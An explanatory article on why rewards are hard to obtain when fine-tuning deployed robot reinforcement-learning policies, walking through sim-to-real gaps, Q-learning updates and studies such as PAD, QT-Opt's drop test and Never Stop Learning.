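# Fine-tuning a deployed reinforcement learning policy with rewards: why the reward is often missing or too costly after deployment

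## What reward fine-tuning is and what it requires

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward signal or reward, that scores the result. The reward may come after every action or only at the end of an attempt. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward over time.

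Much reinforcement learning takes place outside the environment where the policy will be used. For example, a robot may make thousands of attempts in a simulator before it touches a real object. Deployment means using the trained policy in the environment where it has to do its job, and policies often do worse there than in training. The obvious remedy is reward fine-tuning, which continues training the deployed policy in the new environment on rewards collected there. Someone or something in that environment has to produce the rewards, and this requirement is often hard to meet.

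### A cube, a disc and a robot arm

In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a cube across a table onto a red disc. They then moved the arm to a real table, where it received no reward. At each step, the policy receives a camera image and outputs a small movement of the gripper. An episode is one attempt, from a starting arrangement of arm, cube and disc to success, failure or a time limit.

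The rewards of an episode add up to its return, with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and the same reward in 17 steps is worth 0.84. An arm that gets the cube to the disc sooner therefore scores higher.

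Training tries to make the return as large as possible on average. In symbols, the objective is

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where θ (theta) stands for the adjustable weights of the policy network and E for the average over all the episodes that might occur. The environment sits inside that average. Episodes come out of the policy and the environment together, so the same network can have a high J in the simulator and a low J on the table without a single weight having changed. Reward fine-tuning means raising J for the table.

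The reward can be dense or sparse. A dense reward scores every step. For the cube, it could be minus the distance to the disc in metres, which is −0.20 when the cube is 20 centimetres away and −0.18 after a push moves it 2 centimetres closer. A sparse reward scores only an outcome, such as 1 if the cube ends up on the disc and 0 if it doesn't.

Sparse rewards are easier to state than dense ones but harder to learn from. An untrained arm will hardly ever get the cube onto the disc by luck, so nearly every episode scores 0, and the agent can't tell which movements were better. Dense rewards provide that information, but a badly chosen one can mislead the agent. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A mathematical safeguard is to use a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ (phi) is any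 score of how promising a situation is, s is the situation before the action and s′ is the one after. These bonuses cancel along the way, so pushing the cube ten centimetres closer and then ten centimetres back earns almost nothing.

The choice of reward also determines how many measurements are needed. If an episode lasts 50 steps, a hundred episodes with a dense reward require 5,000 measurements of the cube's distance. With a sparse reward, they require a hundred judgments of whether the cube is on the disc, which a person could make in an afternoon. Fine-tuning can often use a sparse reward because it starts from a policy that already works some of the time. An arm that succeeds in half its attempts receives a reward of 1 in half its episodes.

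### From simulation to the real table

Sim-to-real transfer means moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine. A simulator only approximates the physical world, so some difference always remains. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls this difference the "reality gap" and stresses that it consists of many smaller gaps, each caused by a different physical effect that the simulator models inaccurately. The reality gap is one case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those in its deployment.

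In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for an inexpensive robot arm, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When the researchers paired simulated attempts with real ones, the outcomes differed in 67 pairs, and in 57 of those the simulated attempt succeeded while the real one failed. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The sample is small, but the gap arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm displaced it more easily. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) cites earlier work for performance drops as high as 24–30% and attributes them to contact physics, visual appearance and environmental dynamics.

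More varied training in simulation can also improve a policy's real-world performance, without real-world rewards. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a policy trained in an exact digital copy of a scene with a cabinet. It succeeded 100% of the time in simulation but 25% of the time on the real cabinet. With no reward from the real cabinet, stronger random variation in the simulator raised the real success rate to 55%, and training on a range of similar but not identical scenes raised it to 90%. The drawback is that someone has to guess, before deployment, which things will differ from the simulation.

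More training cannot close every gap between simulation and reality. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) distinguishes a dynamics gap (things move differently), a distribution gap (training did not cover the objects, tasks or starting positions that the robot meets) and an objective gap (success in the simulator is not success in reality). Its example of an objective gap is a test that counts an insertion as successful because the part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Fine-tuning on the real machine can help with dynamics and distribution gaps, since the new episodes contain the real friction and the real objects. It cannot close an objective gap if the engineers keep the faulty test, because the training would still reward insertions that do not hold.

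### Where the reward enters the update

Many algorithms can do the training. Q-learning is among the simplest, and it shows plainly where the reward comes in. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on with the best actions it knows. After each step it corrects the estimate. In the notation of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the correction is

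Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means "replace the old value with this". The letter r is the reward that followed the action, and s′ is the situation the action led to. The expression max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next action a′, according to the agent's current estimates, and γ discounts it because it lies one step in the future. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the update target, the number the estimate should move toward. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves in each update, so with α = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way.

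Now let the arm make the last push of an episode. An episode that has ended has no future, so the part with γ drops out and the target is just r. Say the current estimate for this push is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1. The cube lands on the disc, so r = 1:

0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82

The estimate goes up a little, as it should. Suppose instead that the cube lands on the disc just the same, but a faulty detector records a failure, so r = 0:

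0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72

The estimated value of a good push has fallen by four times as much as it should have risen. The estimate is now 0.72, and the arm needs four correctly recorded successes to raise it above 0.8 again.

If nobody records a reward, r has no value, so there is no target to move the estimate toward and it stays at 0.8. A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. With this sparse reward, a zero at the end of an episode means that the push failed, and the algorithm treats it as a failure. Software that fills an empty reward field with 0 by default records every unobserved success as a failure.

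Recording errors do more harm when they depend on the action. If the detector misses one success in four regardless of how the arm pushes, all the estimates shrink by the same proportion, and the best push still has the highest estimate. But suppose the detector fails to detect the cube whenever the arm approaches from the left. Pushes from the left then get low estimates, however well they work, and training steers the policy away from them.

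Under a sparse reward, the earlier steps of an episode have r = 0 by definition, so the agent can compute a target for them even when nobody checks the ending. But that target is then just γ max Q(s′, a′), which relies on the agent's own estimate of what comes next, and on a newly deployed robot those estimates come from the simulator. The new steps show where a push sends the cube on the real surface, but the agent must still rely on its simulator estimates for the value of having the cube there until an outcome arrives.

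In a small example from Murphy, all the values an agent learns come from a single reward. The agent moves along a corridor of three squares and receives a reward of 1 for leaving by the far end. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode the agent happens to leave by the far end, and stepping forward from the last square gets a value of 1. In the second episode the step before it gets 0.9, and in the third the step before that gets 0.81.

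The cube-pushing arm used a more elaborate algorithm, soft actor-critic, which trains a Q estimate alongside a separate policy network. Policy gradient methods can work without Q by making actions more likely when a high return followed them. They also need r, because the return is a sum of rewards.

### Why the simulator has the reward and the table does not

Each step of experience is recorded as a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. On a real robot, only the reward takes extra work to obtain. The camera already supplies the images before and after the movement, which serve as s and s′, and the controller logs the movement it commanded, which is a.

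The reward is also easy to compute in a simulator. The program must hold the exact coordinates of the cube and the disc to work out how the cube moves and to draw it. The distance between them can serve as a dense reward, and checking whether that distance is below some limit gives a sparse one. Either calculation takes a line or two of code, and the computer can repeat it millions of times without a mistake. Roboticists call this information privileged state, and Gao and colleagues list automatic labelling among its uses. Murphy notes that the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment sends out a reward signal, which is true of a simulator but not of a physical table.

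The real arm had a single colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. The image consists of 30,000 numbers, none of which is the position of the cube. Hansen and colleagues had not calibrated the camera, so a program that found the cube in the image could not have converted its location there into centimetres on the table. A program could still look for a cube-coloured patch on top of a red one, which might work well until the lighting changed or the arm blocked the view.

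*Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (2021), a Robohub blog post about the same work, points out that in many deployments the goal of the task stays the same while the images and the physics change. In those cases, the definition of the reward still applies, such as whether a cube is on the disc, but the deployed system loses the means to measure it.

A reward can correct a policy only if it comes from a source that does not share the policy's mistakes. The policy's own Q estimates rate its actions, but they may not meet this requirement, even though the policy evidently finds the cube well enough to push it. The network learned these estimates from simulated images, so if it makes errors on real images, the estimates are likely to be wrong too.

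The rest of the fine-tuning loop is comparatively well understood. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy*, a MATLAB documentation page, compares three ways to divide the work between machines. The one best suited to fast-moving hardware runs the policy on a small control board and the learning algorithm on a desktop computer. The board periodically sends its recorded experience to the desktop, which sends back updated weights. The comparison covers timing, memory and computing power, but not where the reward in each record comes from.

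The reward could come from several sources. Sensors built into the machine may detect the result, as when a gripper's fingers can't close fully because an object is between them. Engineers may write code that computes a score from things the machine can measure, such as its speed. A person may watch and mark each episode as a success or a failure, or a trained model may do the same from camera images. If the policy runs inside a software product, users' behaviour may provide the reward. Murphy describes systems that choose which advertisement to show on a web page and treat a click as the reward.

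### Unavailable or unscalable

People who doubt that reward fine-tuning is practical tend to object both that the reward is missing after deployment and that it would take too much work to provide. Hansen and colleagues write in their abstract that further training "cannot be done if the new environment offers no reward signal", and in their introduction that building a reward for deployment is often impractical and may take substantial engineering effort. In the blog post they write that a reward often requires human feedback or careful engineering, "neither of which are scalable solutions". These are different problems, and showing that each has been solved requires different evidence.

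A reward is unavailable when nothing present can measure it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes cups. The robot can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but it can't determine from positions alone whether a cup is clean. Adding one suitable sensor, or one person who presses a button to give the reward, is enough to make the reward available.

A reward is unscalable when it can be had, but the cost grows with each task, site or robot. Put a person next to the cube-pushing arm and the reward is available. If each verdict takes ten seconds, a hundred episodes take about 17 minutes, which hardly anyone would call a burden. A thousand arms on a thousand different tables would take some 280 hours, and the count starts again when the customer wants the arm to push something else. (These figures are only for illustration, and they leave out the time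 it takes to put the cube back after each attempt.)

The time, work and money a reward requires depend on its source. If a person provides the reward, the time they spend grows with the number of episodes. A hand-written detector takes a lot of work to write but almost none per episode, though a new object or goal may require another detector. A sensor that does not come with the robot has to be bought for every robot. Calling a reward unscalable is therefore not very informative unless it is clear what is growing, such as the number of episodes, tasks or robots. A factory with one arm that will do one job for ten years can afford a measurement that would be too expensive for a company selling household robots.

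A reward that is easy to obtain can still be wrong. A model that has learned to recognise success on one table may misjudge it on the next, because the distribution shift that affects the policy can also affect the model. The model could provide a reward on every table, but on some tables that reward would move estimates to 0.72 when they should be 0.82.

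## A robot arm moved from simulation to a real table without rewards

Hansen and colleagues used no reward after deployment, which avoided both the effort of providing one and the danger of using a wrong one. Their method, policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), continues training the arm's policy on a self-supervised objective, a different task whose correct answers come from the data itself. Here the camera and the motor commands supply those answers, so nobody has to provide a reward or a label.

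### The argument against rewards

Outside the simulator, a reward requires human feedback or engineering, so Hansen and colleagues call fine-tuning on rewards the "naïve way" to adapt a policy. They cite an earlier robot-grasping study as an example.

The paper asserts that rewards are costly but doesn't count labelling hours or estimate the engineering work. The closest it comes to measuring the cost is an appendix on fine-tuning with rewards for 1, 10 and 100 episodes, which shows how many episodes someone would have to score but not how much work each one would take.

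Roboticists already had an alternative, domain randomization, that needs no rewards from the new environment. It randomly varies the simulator during training, as in the work that raised the success rate on the real cabinet, and leaves the policy unchanged afterwards. For the cube-pushing arm, each episode might have a different table colour, lighting, camera angle and friction. A policy can't rely on the table being grey if it is grey in only one episode out of fifty.

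Engineers have to guess what will change, and Hansen and colleagues point out that a wider range of training conditions also makes learning harder. Ten possible values for each of five properties, for instance, give 100,000 combinations. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, a study of walking robots, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) add that engineers must also be able to simulate each change accurately. Domain randomization thus avoids the need to build a reward for the real table but requires more work on the simulator.

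### One update per camera image

PAD divides the policy network into an encoder and an action head, and adds a self-supervised head. The encoder turns the camera image into features, a list of numbers that describe what is in the image. The action head turns the features into a movement of the gripper. The self-supervised head uses the same features to solve the self-supervised task.

For the arm, this task is inverse dynamics, which means working out from the images before and after a movement what the movement was. The controller has logged the command it sent, so the correct answer is always on record. The loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, can be the squared difference between the two:

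L(θₑ, θₛ) = ‖aₜ − πₛ(πₑ(sₜ), πₑ(sₜ₊₁))‖²

Here sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the two images and aₜ is the action taken between them. The encoder is πₑ, with weights θₑ, and the self-supervised head is πₛ, with weights θₛ. If the command was 2 centimetres to the right and the prediction is 1.5 centimetres, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25.

In the simulator, the network learns both tasks together. Training tries to make

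J(θₑ, θₐ) − wL(θₑ, θₛ)

as large as possible, where J is the average return, θₐ stands for the weights of the action head, and w sets how much the self-supervised task counts. Both heads receive the same features, so the encoder has to learn features that are useful for pushing the cube and also for recognising movements.

On the real table there are no rewards, so the algorithm can no longer train on J. It can still compute L. After each movement the camera takes a new image, the self-supervised head predicts the movement, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the logged command. It then makes one small correction to the encoder:

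θₑ ← θₑ − η∇L

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the loss smaller, and η (eta) sets the size of each update. The action head then chooses the next movement from the corrected features. Its weights stay as they were in the simulator, so its behaviour changes only because its input has changed. An episode of 50 steps gives about 50 corrections, and the system doesn't have to collect a data set first.

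Suppose a disco light sweeps across the table. The encoder was trained only under steady light, so its features may change as if the gripper had moved. The predicted movements then differ from the logged commands, and correcting these errors makes the encoder respond less to the light. If this helps the features locate the gripper more accurately, the action head can aim its pushes better.

The last step of that story is an assumption. To a first approximation, one small correction changes the average return by

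ΔJ ≈ −η ∇J · ∇L

The return rises only if ∇J · ∇L is negative, meaning that encoder changes that reduce the prediction error also tend to improve the pushing. Hansen and colleagues describe this condition as the gradients of the two objectives being sufficiently correlated. Joint training in the simulator makes this more likely, but nobody can check it on the real table because estimating ∇J requires rewards.

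### Results on the table and in simulation

Hansen and colleagues tested a Kinova robot arm on two tasks, reaching and pushing, in three environments: a table that resembled the simulated one, a table with a cloth that increased friction, and a table under moving disco lights. They ran each task in each environment 25 times with adaptation and 25 times without. Both versions of the policy had been trained with the inverse-dynamics head, so they differed only in whether the policy was updated after deployment.

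On the cloth, the arm pushed the cube to its goal in 16 of 25 runs (64%) without adaptation and 22 of 25 (88%) with it. Under the disco lights, it succeeded in 18 of 25 runs (72%) without adaptation and 21 of 25 (84%) with it. The results for pushing are encouraging, but they rest on few runs. Even if adaptation had no effect, a gap of at least six runs in either direction would occur about one time in ten, and a gap of three would be common.

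Somebody had to judge whether each of the 300 runs in the comparison had succeeded, and that judgment is a sparse reward. A reward was therefore available in the laboratory, but Hansen and colleagues withheld it from the policy to find out how well the arm would do where nobody judges whether it has succeeded.

Most of their evidence comes from simulation, where computing the return is easy. They built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents learn to control simulated bodies in a fixed scene and then perform the same tasks with random colours or a video playing in the background. Across all the experiments, adaptation improved the result in 31 of 36 environments. Six of these were settings on the real arm, and in simulation alone adaptation helped in 26 of 30. Adapted policies also did better than domain randomization in most environments. These counts don't measure how large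 the improvements were.

The benchmark also helps separate the effect of adapting after deployment from that of self-supervised training beforehand. Hansen and colleagues compared PAD with CURL, which trains a network to match two crops of the same image. CURL generalised no better than a policy trained with inverse dynamics and then kept fixed. PAD could adapt even when the video background kept changing, while policies without adaptation tended to fail under those conditions.

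### A maze where adaptation made the agent worse

PAD failed badly in one set of experiments, which used CRLMaze, a first-person navigation task in a simulated three-dimensional maze. When Hansen and colleagues adapted the agent with inverse dynamics, its average return fell in all four environments. Under changed lights, it fell from 239 to −460. Even in the unchanged training maze, where the policy had nothing to adapt to, it fell from 585 to −416.

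A plausible explanation is that inverse dynamics is too easy in a maze. When the agent turns left, the whole view slides to the right, so a network can work out the action from that motion alone. Corrections that improve this prediction may damage the features that the action head needs for navigation.

A different self-supervised objective, rotation prediction, helped in the same maze. The algorithm rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. To do this, the network must learn something about how walls and floors look when upright, which is probably closer to what a navigating agent needs.

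Hansen and colleagues could tell which objective worked because the simulator gave them the returns. A deployed agent without rewards has only the loss, which doesn't show whether the agent is improving, because the loss can shrink while the return falls. The cube-pushing arm under the disco lights and the agent in the maze could both show a steadily falling prediction error, even though one is getting better at its task and the other is getting worse.

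A drop from 585 to −416 would be obvious after a handful of scored episodes, and an operator could then switch the adaptation off. This check needs far fewer rewards than training does, so the difficulty of collecting rewards is a much weaker argument against collecting any at all than against fine-tuning with them.

### The goal has to stay the same

PAD assumes that the task has not changed and that the policy's errors come from misjudging what the camera shows or how things move. This is often true of a policy trained in a simulator.

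The method can't teach the arm a new goal. If the owner now wants the cube on a blue disc, the arm still pushes it toward the red one. Each push produces a pair of images and a logged command, from which the algorithm computes L as before, but L is the same whichever disc the owner wants.

Better features cannot close an objective gap, because the policy has already learned from the simulator's faulty test of success. Hansen and colleagues envisioned future agents that would learn from both explicit human feedback and unsupervised interaction.

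### Small gains for large robot models

By 2026 researchers were testing adaptation without rewards on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *TTT-VLA* (2026), a study of one such adaptation method, credits PAD with showing that self-supervised signals can help robot policies adapt, but notes that the evidence came from small policies.

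With larger policies, the gains have been modest. In *VANE*, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) adapted a VLA on simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They kept the network's weights fixed and changed only its latent prompt, a small block of learned numbers that the network receives along with the image and the instruction. The self-supervised task was to predict the robot's current state. Adaptation raised the success rate from 64.1% to 66.1% when each of the four tasks had its own prompt, but lowered it to 63.3% when all four shared one, mainly because the robot got worse at placing a spoon on a cloth.

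Ji and colleagues then changed the self-supervised task to predicting features of a later camera image, and added a safeguard. The algorithm tries each update on a copy of the prompt while the old prompt still controls the robot. It switches to the new prompt only if that prompt better predicts the images that follow. In one comparison, the policy succeeded in 67.5% of attempts without adaptation, 67.3% when the algorithm kept every update, and 69.0% when it kept only updates that improved prediction.

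The abstract reports a larger gain, 3.2 percentage points, for the full system over an earlier form of adaptation. Most of that gain came from a better prompt structure that the network learned before deployment. With the new structure, the policy reached 70.7% without adaptation, and adaptation added half a point. On a second simulated robot, the effect of adaptation ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1.

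The safeguard also does not solve the maze problem. Because it compares prediction errors, it can reject an update that makes the predictions worse, but it will accept one that improves the predictions and harms the task. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) also addresses which changes to keep, for agents that navigate by written instructions. Its method compares what the agent observes after a move with what the original policy led it to expect. This comparison also doesn't measure whether the agent reached its destination.

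Occasional outcome labels would reveal a collapse like the one in the maze, but not small losses. To distinguish a success rate of 63.3% from one of 64.1% with reasonable confidence, someone would have to label almost 30,000 attempts with each version of the policy.

### Correcting the commands instead of the policy

In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) achieved much larger gains without changing the policy. They studied changes that a camera image doesn't show, such as a weakened joint or an object that is heavier than it looks. In these cases the policy's plan is usually still right, but the arm doesn't carry it out fully.

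Zhang and colleagues use inverse dynamics to measure how the arm has changed. They first train an inverse-dynamics model on the original robot. After deployment, the model takes the movement that the arm actually made, as recorded by its joint sensors, and computes the command that would have produced this movement on the original robot. If the controller sent a command of 4 and the model returns 2, the arm is responding at half strength. In the simplest case, the relation is

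ν = ax + b

where x is the command sent, ν (nu) is the command the original robot would have needed, a is the strength of the response, and b is a constant push or pull. To get a planned movement p, the controller has to send (p − b)/a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a planned movement of 2 needs a command of 4.

To avoid reacting to random jitter in these measurements, RoboAda weighs three hypotheses: nothing has changed, the strength and offset have changed, or the response depends on the situation, as when a load pulls on the arm only while the gripper holds an object. Each hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts new movements. The commands stay close to the plan unless the evidence favours a change.

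Across five policies and eleven kinds of physical change, the average success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. When objects looked the same but were 100 times heavier, the success rate rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. On an unchanged robot, the corrected policies' success rates stayed within four percentage points of the originals.

Zhang and colleagues also built their own versions of seven other adaptation methods and tried them with one of the policies. On an unchanged robot, the policy succeeded in 95.0% of attempts without adaptation, and six of the seven methods lowered this to between 47.5% and 93.8%. The methods were designed for other kinds of systems, so they may do better in their original form. Still, like PAD's failure in the unchanged maze, the result shows that adaptation can do harm even when there is nothing to correct.

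All the RoboAda experiments took place in simulation. The method also corrects only how the arm executes a plan, so if the policy misidentifies the cube or misunderstands the instruction, RoboAda will help the arm carry out the wrong plan accurately.

### Training on the policy's own estimates

Alfarra and colleagues tested their method on a physical robot. They replaced the missing reward with Q estimates learned in simulation, although such estimates may share the policy's errors. They kept the estimates fixed and adjusted the policy so that its actions got higher estimated values in situations the robot had recently met.

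Some actions may get high estimates only because nothing like them occurred in training. The full method, TEMPO, partly addresses this. Its Q network assigns probabilities to a range of possible returns, and TEMPO gives a bonus to actions whose possible returns are spread out. The bonus makes the policy less likely to follow a single overconfident estimate. TEMPO also trains mostly on the situations with the lowest estimated values, where the robot is presumably in trouble.

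For the physical test, they fixed weights to the two left calves of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and let it adapt for four minutes using its onboard computer. They then scored how closely it followed commands to walk at a given speed and turning rate, out of a maximum of 150. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7, and the scores for all five commands improved, by 2% to 15%.

These gains are moderate, and the initial policy was fragile. Alfarra and colleagues had trained it on flat ground without domain randomization to isolate the effect of adaptation. But in simulation, TEMPO also improved a policy designed to adjust to changes in the robot's body, so the gains don't come only from weak initial training.

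The old Q estimates may have remained useful here because the weights changed how the legs moved but not what the sensor readings meant. Walking performance is also comparatively easy to measure. Alfarra and colleagues calculated their score at every step from the difference between commanded and actual speed, and used it only to evaluate the robot. A robot that can measure its own speed during normal work could use the same score as a dense reward.

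## Grasping robots that can check their own success

A grasping robot can measure its own success by testing whether it is holding something. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Google used such a test to score hundreds of thousands of grasps with hardly any human labelling. They then changed the lighting, the objects and the arm, and trained the policy further on grasps made under the new conditions. The work is old by the standards of robot learning, but it shows how well fine-tuning with rewards can work when rewards are very easy to obtain.

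### An earlier arm with a coloured target

In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (2016), Rusu, Večerík and colleagues had already continued training a simulator-trained policy on a real arm with an automatic reward. The arm had to reach for a coloured target on a table. A program tracked the target by its colour, and the arm received a reward of 1 whenever its palm was within 10 centimetres of it. An episode lasted up to 50 steps, so a good policy could score more than 30 points.

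Learning the task in simulation took about 50 million steps, which would have taken 53 days of nonstop movement on the real arm. Training on the real arm lasted about 60,000 steps, or four hours. To learn from so few steps, Rusu and colleagues used a progressive network. It keeps the simulator-trained network fixed and adds a smaller one beside it, which receives the fixed network's internal features as extra input. At the start, the combined network acts exactly like the old one, so it reaches the target some of the time and collects rewards.

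The progressive network reached 34 points, while a network with random initial weights received no reward in its four hours. Rusu and colleagues considered this the greatest risk of their approach, since rewards in the real world might be too sparse for a poor policy to improve in a practical amount of time, or absent altogether. Their own reward relied on a target that a program could find by colour and that somebody had to move by hand every third episode.

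### The drop test

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) found a reward that works for ordinary objects. Seven robot arms each had a bin of four to ten objects and an over-the-shoulder camera. At every step, the policy could move or turn the gripper, open or close it, or end the episode, which lasted 20 steps at most.

After each attempt, the arm moves out of the camera's view and the camera takes a picture of the bin. The arm then opens its gripper over the bin to drop whatever it is holding, and the camera takes a second picture. A program subtracts one picture from the other and records a success if the difference exceeds a set threshold. The pictures are nearly identical unless a toy fell from the gripper and changed the pixels where it landed.

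A successful grasp earns a reward of 1, provided the gripper was above a certain height when the episode ended. A failed grasp earns 0. Each step before the end also carries a penalty of 0.05, which encourages the policy to finish quickly.

The program doesn't have to recognise the toy or locate it, so the test avoids the difficulty of locating a cube in an uncalibrated image. The test needs only the camera that the policy already uses, and it returns the object to the bin for the next attempt. The arms could therefore run unattended at night and on weekends, and during business hours people only had to swap the objects every four hours. In four months the arms made 580,000 grasps. At ten seconds per grasp, judging them all would have taken a person about 1,600 hours.

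Other robots have used different physical checks. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), a grasp counted as successful if the gripper's fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart. This check often missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test. The robot in *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) had a force sensor in its gripper and recorded 23,000 attempts in 60 hours.

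The drop test is sometimes wrong. The final QT-Opt policy succeeded in 96% of its grasps on objects it had not seen in training. Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed its 28 recorded failures and found that three were actually successes. They suspect that the test can miss small objects. They don't report a similar review of the recorded successes, so it is unclear how many of those were failures.

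Three missed successes among nearly 700 do little harm. But with a higher error rate, the policy might learn to leave small objects in the bin, because grasping any object earns the reward and grasping a large one earns it more reliably.

### Learning from old grasps

QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning, so each update requires finding the best next action, but a gripper that can move any distance in any direction has infinitely many possible actions. QT-Opt samples 64 of them, keeps the six with the highest estimated values, samples 64 more that resemble those six, and uses the best one.

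The algorithm can learn from grasps recorded under any policy. The policy succeeded 87% of the time when trained only on the 580,000 stored grasps. The arms then collected another 28,000 grasps with the latest version of the policy while training continued, which raised the success rate to 96%. The new grasps were less than 5% of the data, but they contained the policy's current mistakes, which the older grasps did not.

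### Five changes to the robot and its surroundings

In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to make this policy fail. On six difficult test objects in the original scene, it succeeded 86% of the time. A bin floor of a different uniform colour, household lamps and a gripper shifted 5 centimetres sideways made no difference. The policy also picked up labelled drink bottles 98% of the time, although it had never trained on bottles.

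They therefore made the changes more severe until the success rate dropped. They glued a checkerboard to the bottom of the bin, and the arm tried to pick up the edges of the squares. They placed a bright halogen lamp level with the workspace, shifted the gripper 10 centimetres sideways, and fitted a longer, narrower gripper. They also filled the bin with completely transparent bottles, and the arm often closed its gripper where two bottles touched.

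For each change, they adapted the policy in five steps:

1. Pre-train a grasping policy with QT-Opt on the original robot and scene.
2. Let this policy attempt grasps in the changed scene, and record the attempts with their rewards.
3. Restart QT-Opt from the pre-trained weights, with both the old and the new grasps as data.
4. Update the network at a quarter of the original learning rate, drawing training examples equally from the old and the new grasps.
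5. Test the resulting policy on the robot in the changed scene.

The equal mix in step 4 matters because the two data sets differ so much in size. Pre-training used about 608,000 grasps, and each change had at most 800 new ones. If the algorithm drew from a single pool, only about one grasp in 760 would come from the changed scene.

Julian and colleagues collected 800 grasps for each change and another 800 in the original scene. They trained separate policies on 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 of these grasps and tested each policy on at least 50 grasps. The table shows the percentage of test grasps that succeeded.

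| Scene | Before | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 50 | 67 | 48 | 71 | 47 | 89 | 90 |
| Harsh lighting | 32 | 23 | 16 | 52 | 44 | 58 | 63 |
| Gripper offset | 43 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 91 | 98 |
| Transparent bottles | 49 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| Extended gripper | 75 | 93 | 67 | 80 | 51 | 90 | 69 |
| Original scene | 86 | 98 | 81 | 84 | 78 | 93 | 89 |

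After fine-tuning on 800 new grasps, which took about eight hours of robot time, the success rate rose from 50% to 90% on the checkerboard, from 32% to 63% under the lamp and from 43% to 98% with the offset gripper. These gains are too large to be luck. The rise from 49% to 66% on transparent bottles is less certain. With 50 test grasps per policy, a gap that large would appear about one time in twelve even if fine-tuning had no effect. With the extended gripper, the success rate went from 75% to 69%, which could be a small loss or no change.

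The improvements on the first page of the paper look larger because they use the best of the six results in each row. For four of the changes, the best result came after 800 grasps, so using the best instead of the 800-grasp result makes no difference. For the extended gripper, the best result was 93%, after only 25 grasps. A robot's owner could not have known that 25 grasps would work better than 800, and testing all six policies would take another 300 grasps. The highest score from six short tests also tends to overstate the policy's true success rate. If six policies all had a true success rate of 80% and each were tested on 50 grasps, the highest score would average about 87%.

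A few new rewards were enough here because the policy had already learned from many others. When Julian and colleagues trained a network with random initial weights on the same 800 grasps, it succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time, depending on the scene. A network that had first learned to classify photographs did little better, reaching at most 47%. The drop test therefore contributed most during pre-training, before anything changed, by supplying the rewards.

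Starting from a working policy also mattered in simulation. In the conference version of the paper, Julian and colleagues used 75 grasps to adapt a simulated arm from grasping opaque objects to grasping transparent ones. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the original success rate, but a progressive network never exceeded 10% success. Its new connections start with random weights, and 75 grasps were probably too few to train them. Rusu and colleagues found progressive networks better than fine-tuning, but they had four hours of data and a reward that could arrive at every step.

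A deployed robot may meet several changes one after another. Julian and colleagues also adapted a single policy to all five changes in turn, using 800 grasps for each. Its success rates were within eight percentage points of those of policies adapted to only one change, and the differences were not statistically significant. This required 4,000 rewards in total.

### Rewards for deciding when to stop

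Julian and colleagues also needed rewards to decide how long to train. They trained a policy for the offset gripper on 400 grasps and tested it on the real arm after different numbers of gradient steps (small corrections to the network's weights). The success rate rose until about 500,000 steps, then fell steeply to below that of the starting policy.

The cause was overfitting, in which the network fits its particular examples instead of what they have in common. At 20 steps each, 400 grasps provide at most 8,000 recorded movements. If every gradient step used 32 movements, as in QT-Opt, and half of them were new, 500,000 gradient steps would use each new movement at least a thousand times.

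Only the trials on the real arm revealed the decline. The Q estimates could not reliably show it, because the network had fitted them to the same 400 grasps and they might stay high while the arm missed. PAD's prediction error has the same weakness. Rewards collected before training don't help either, because they measure the old policy's grasps.

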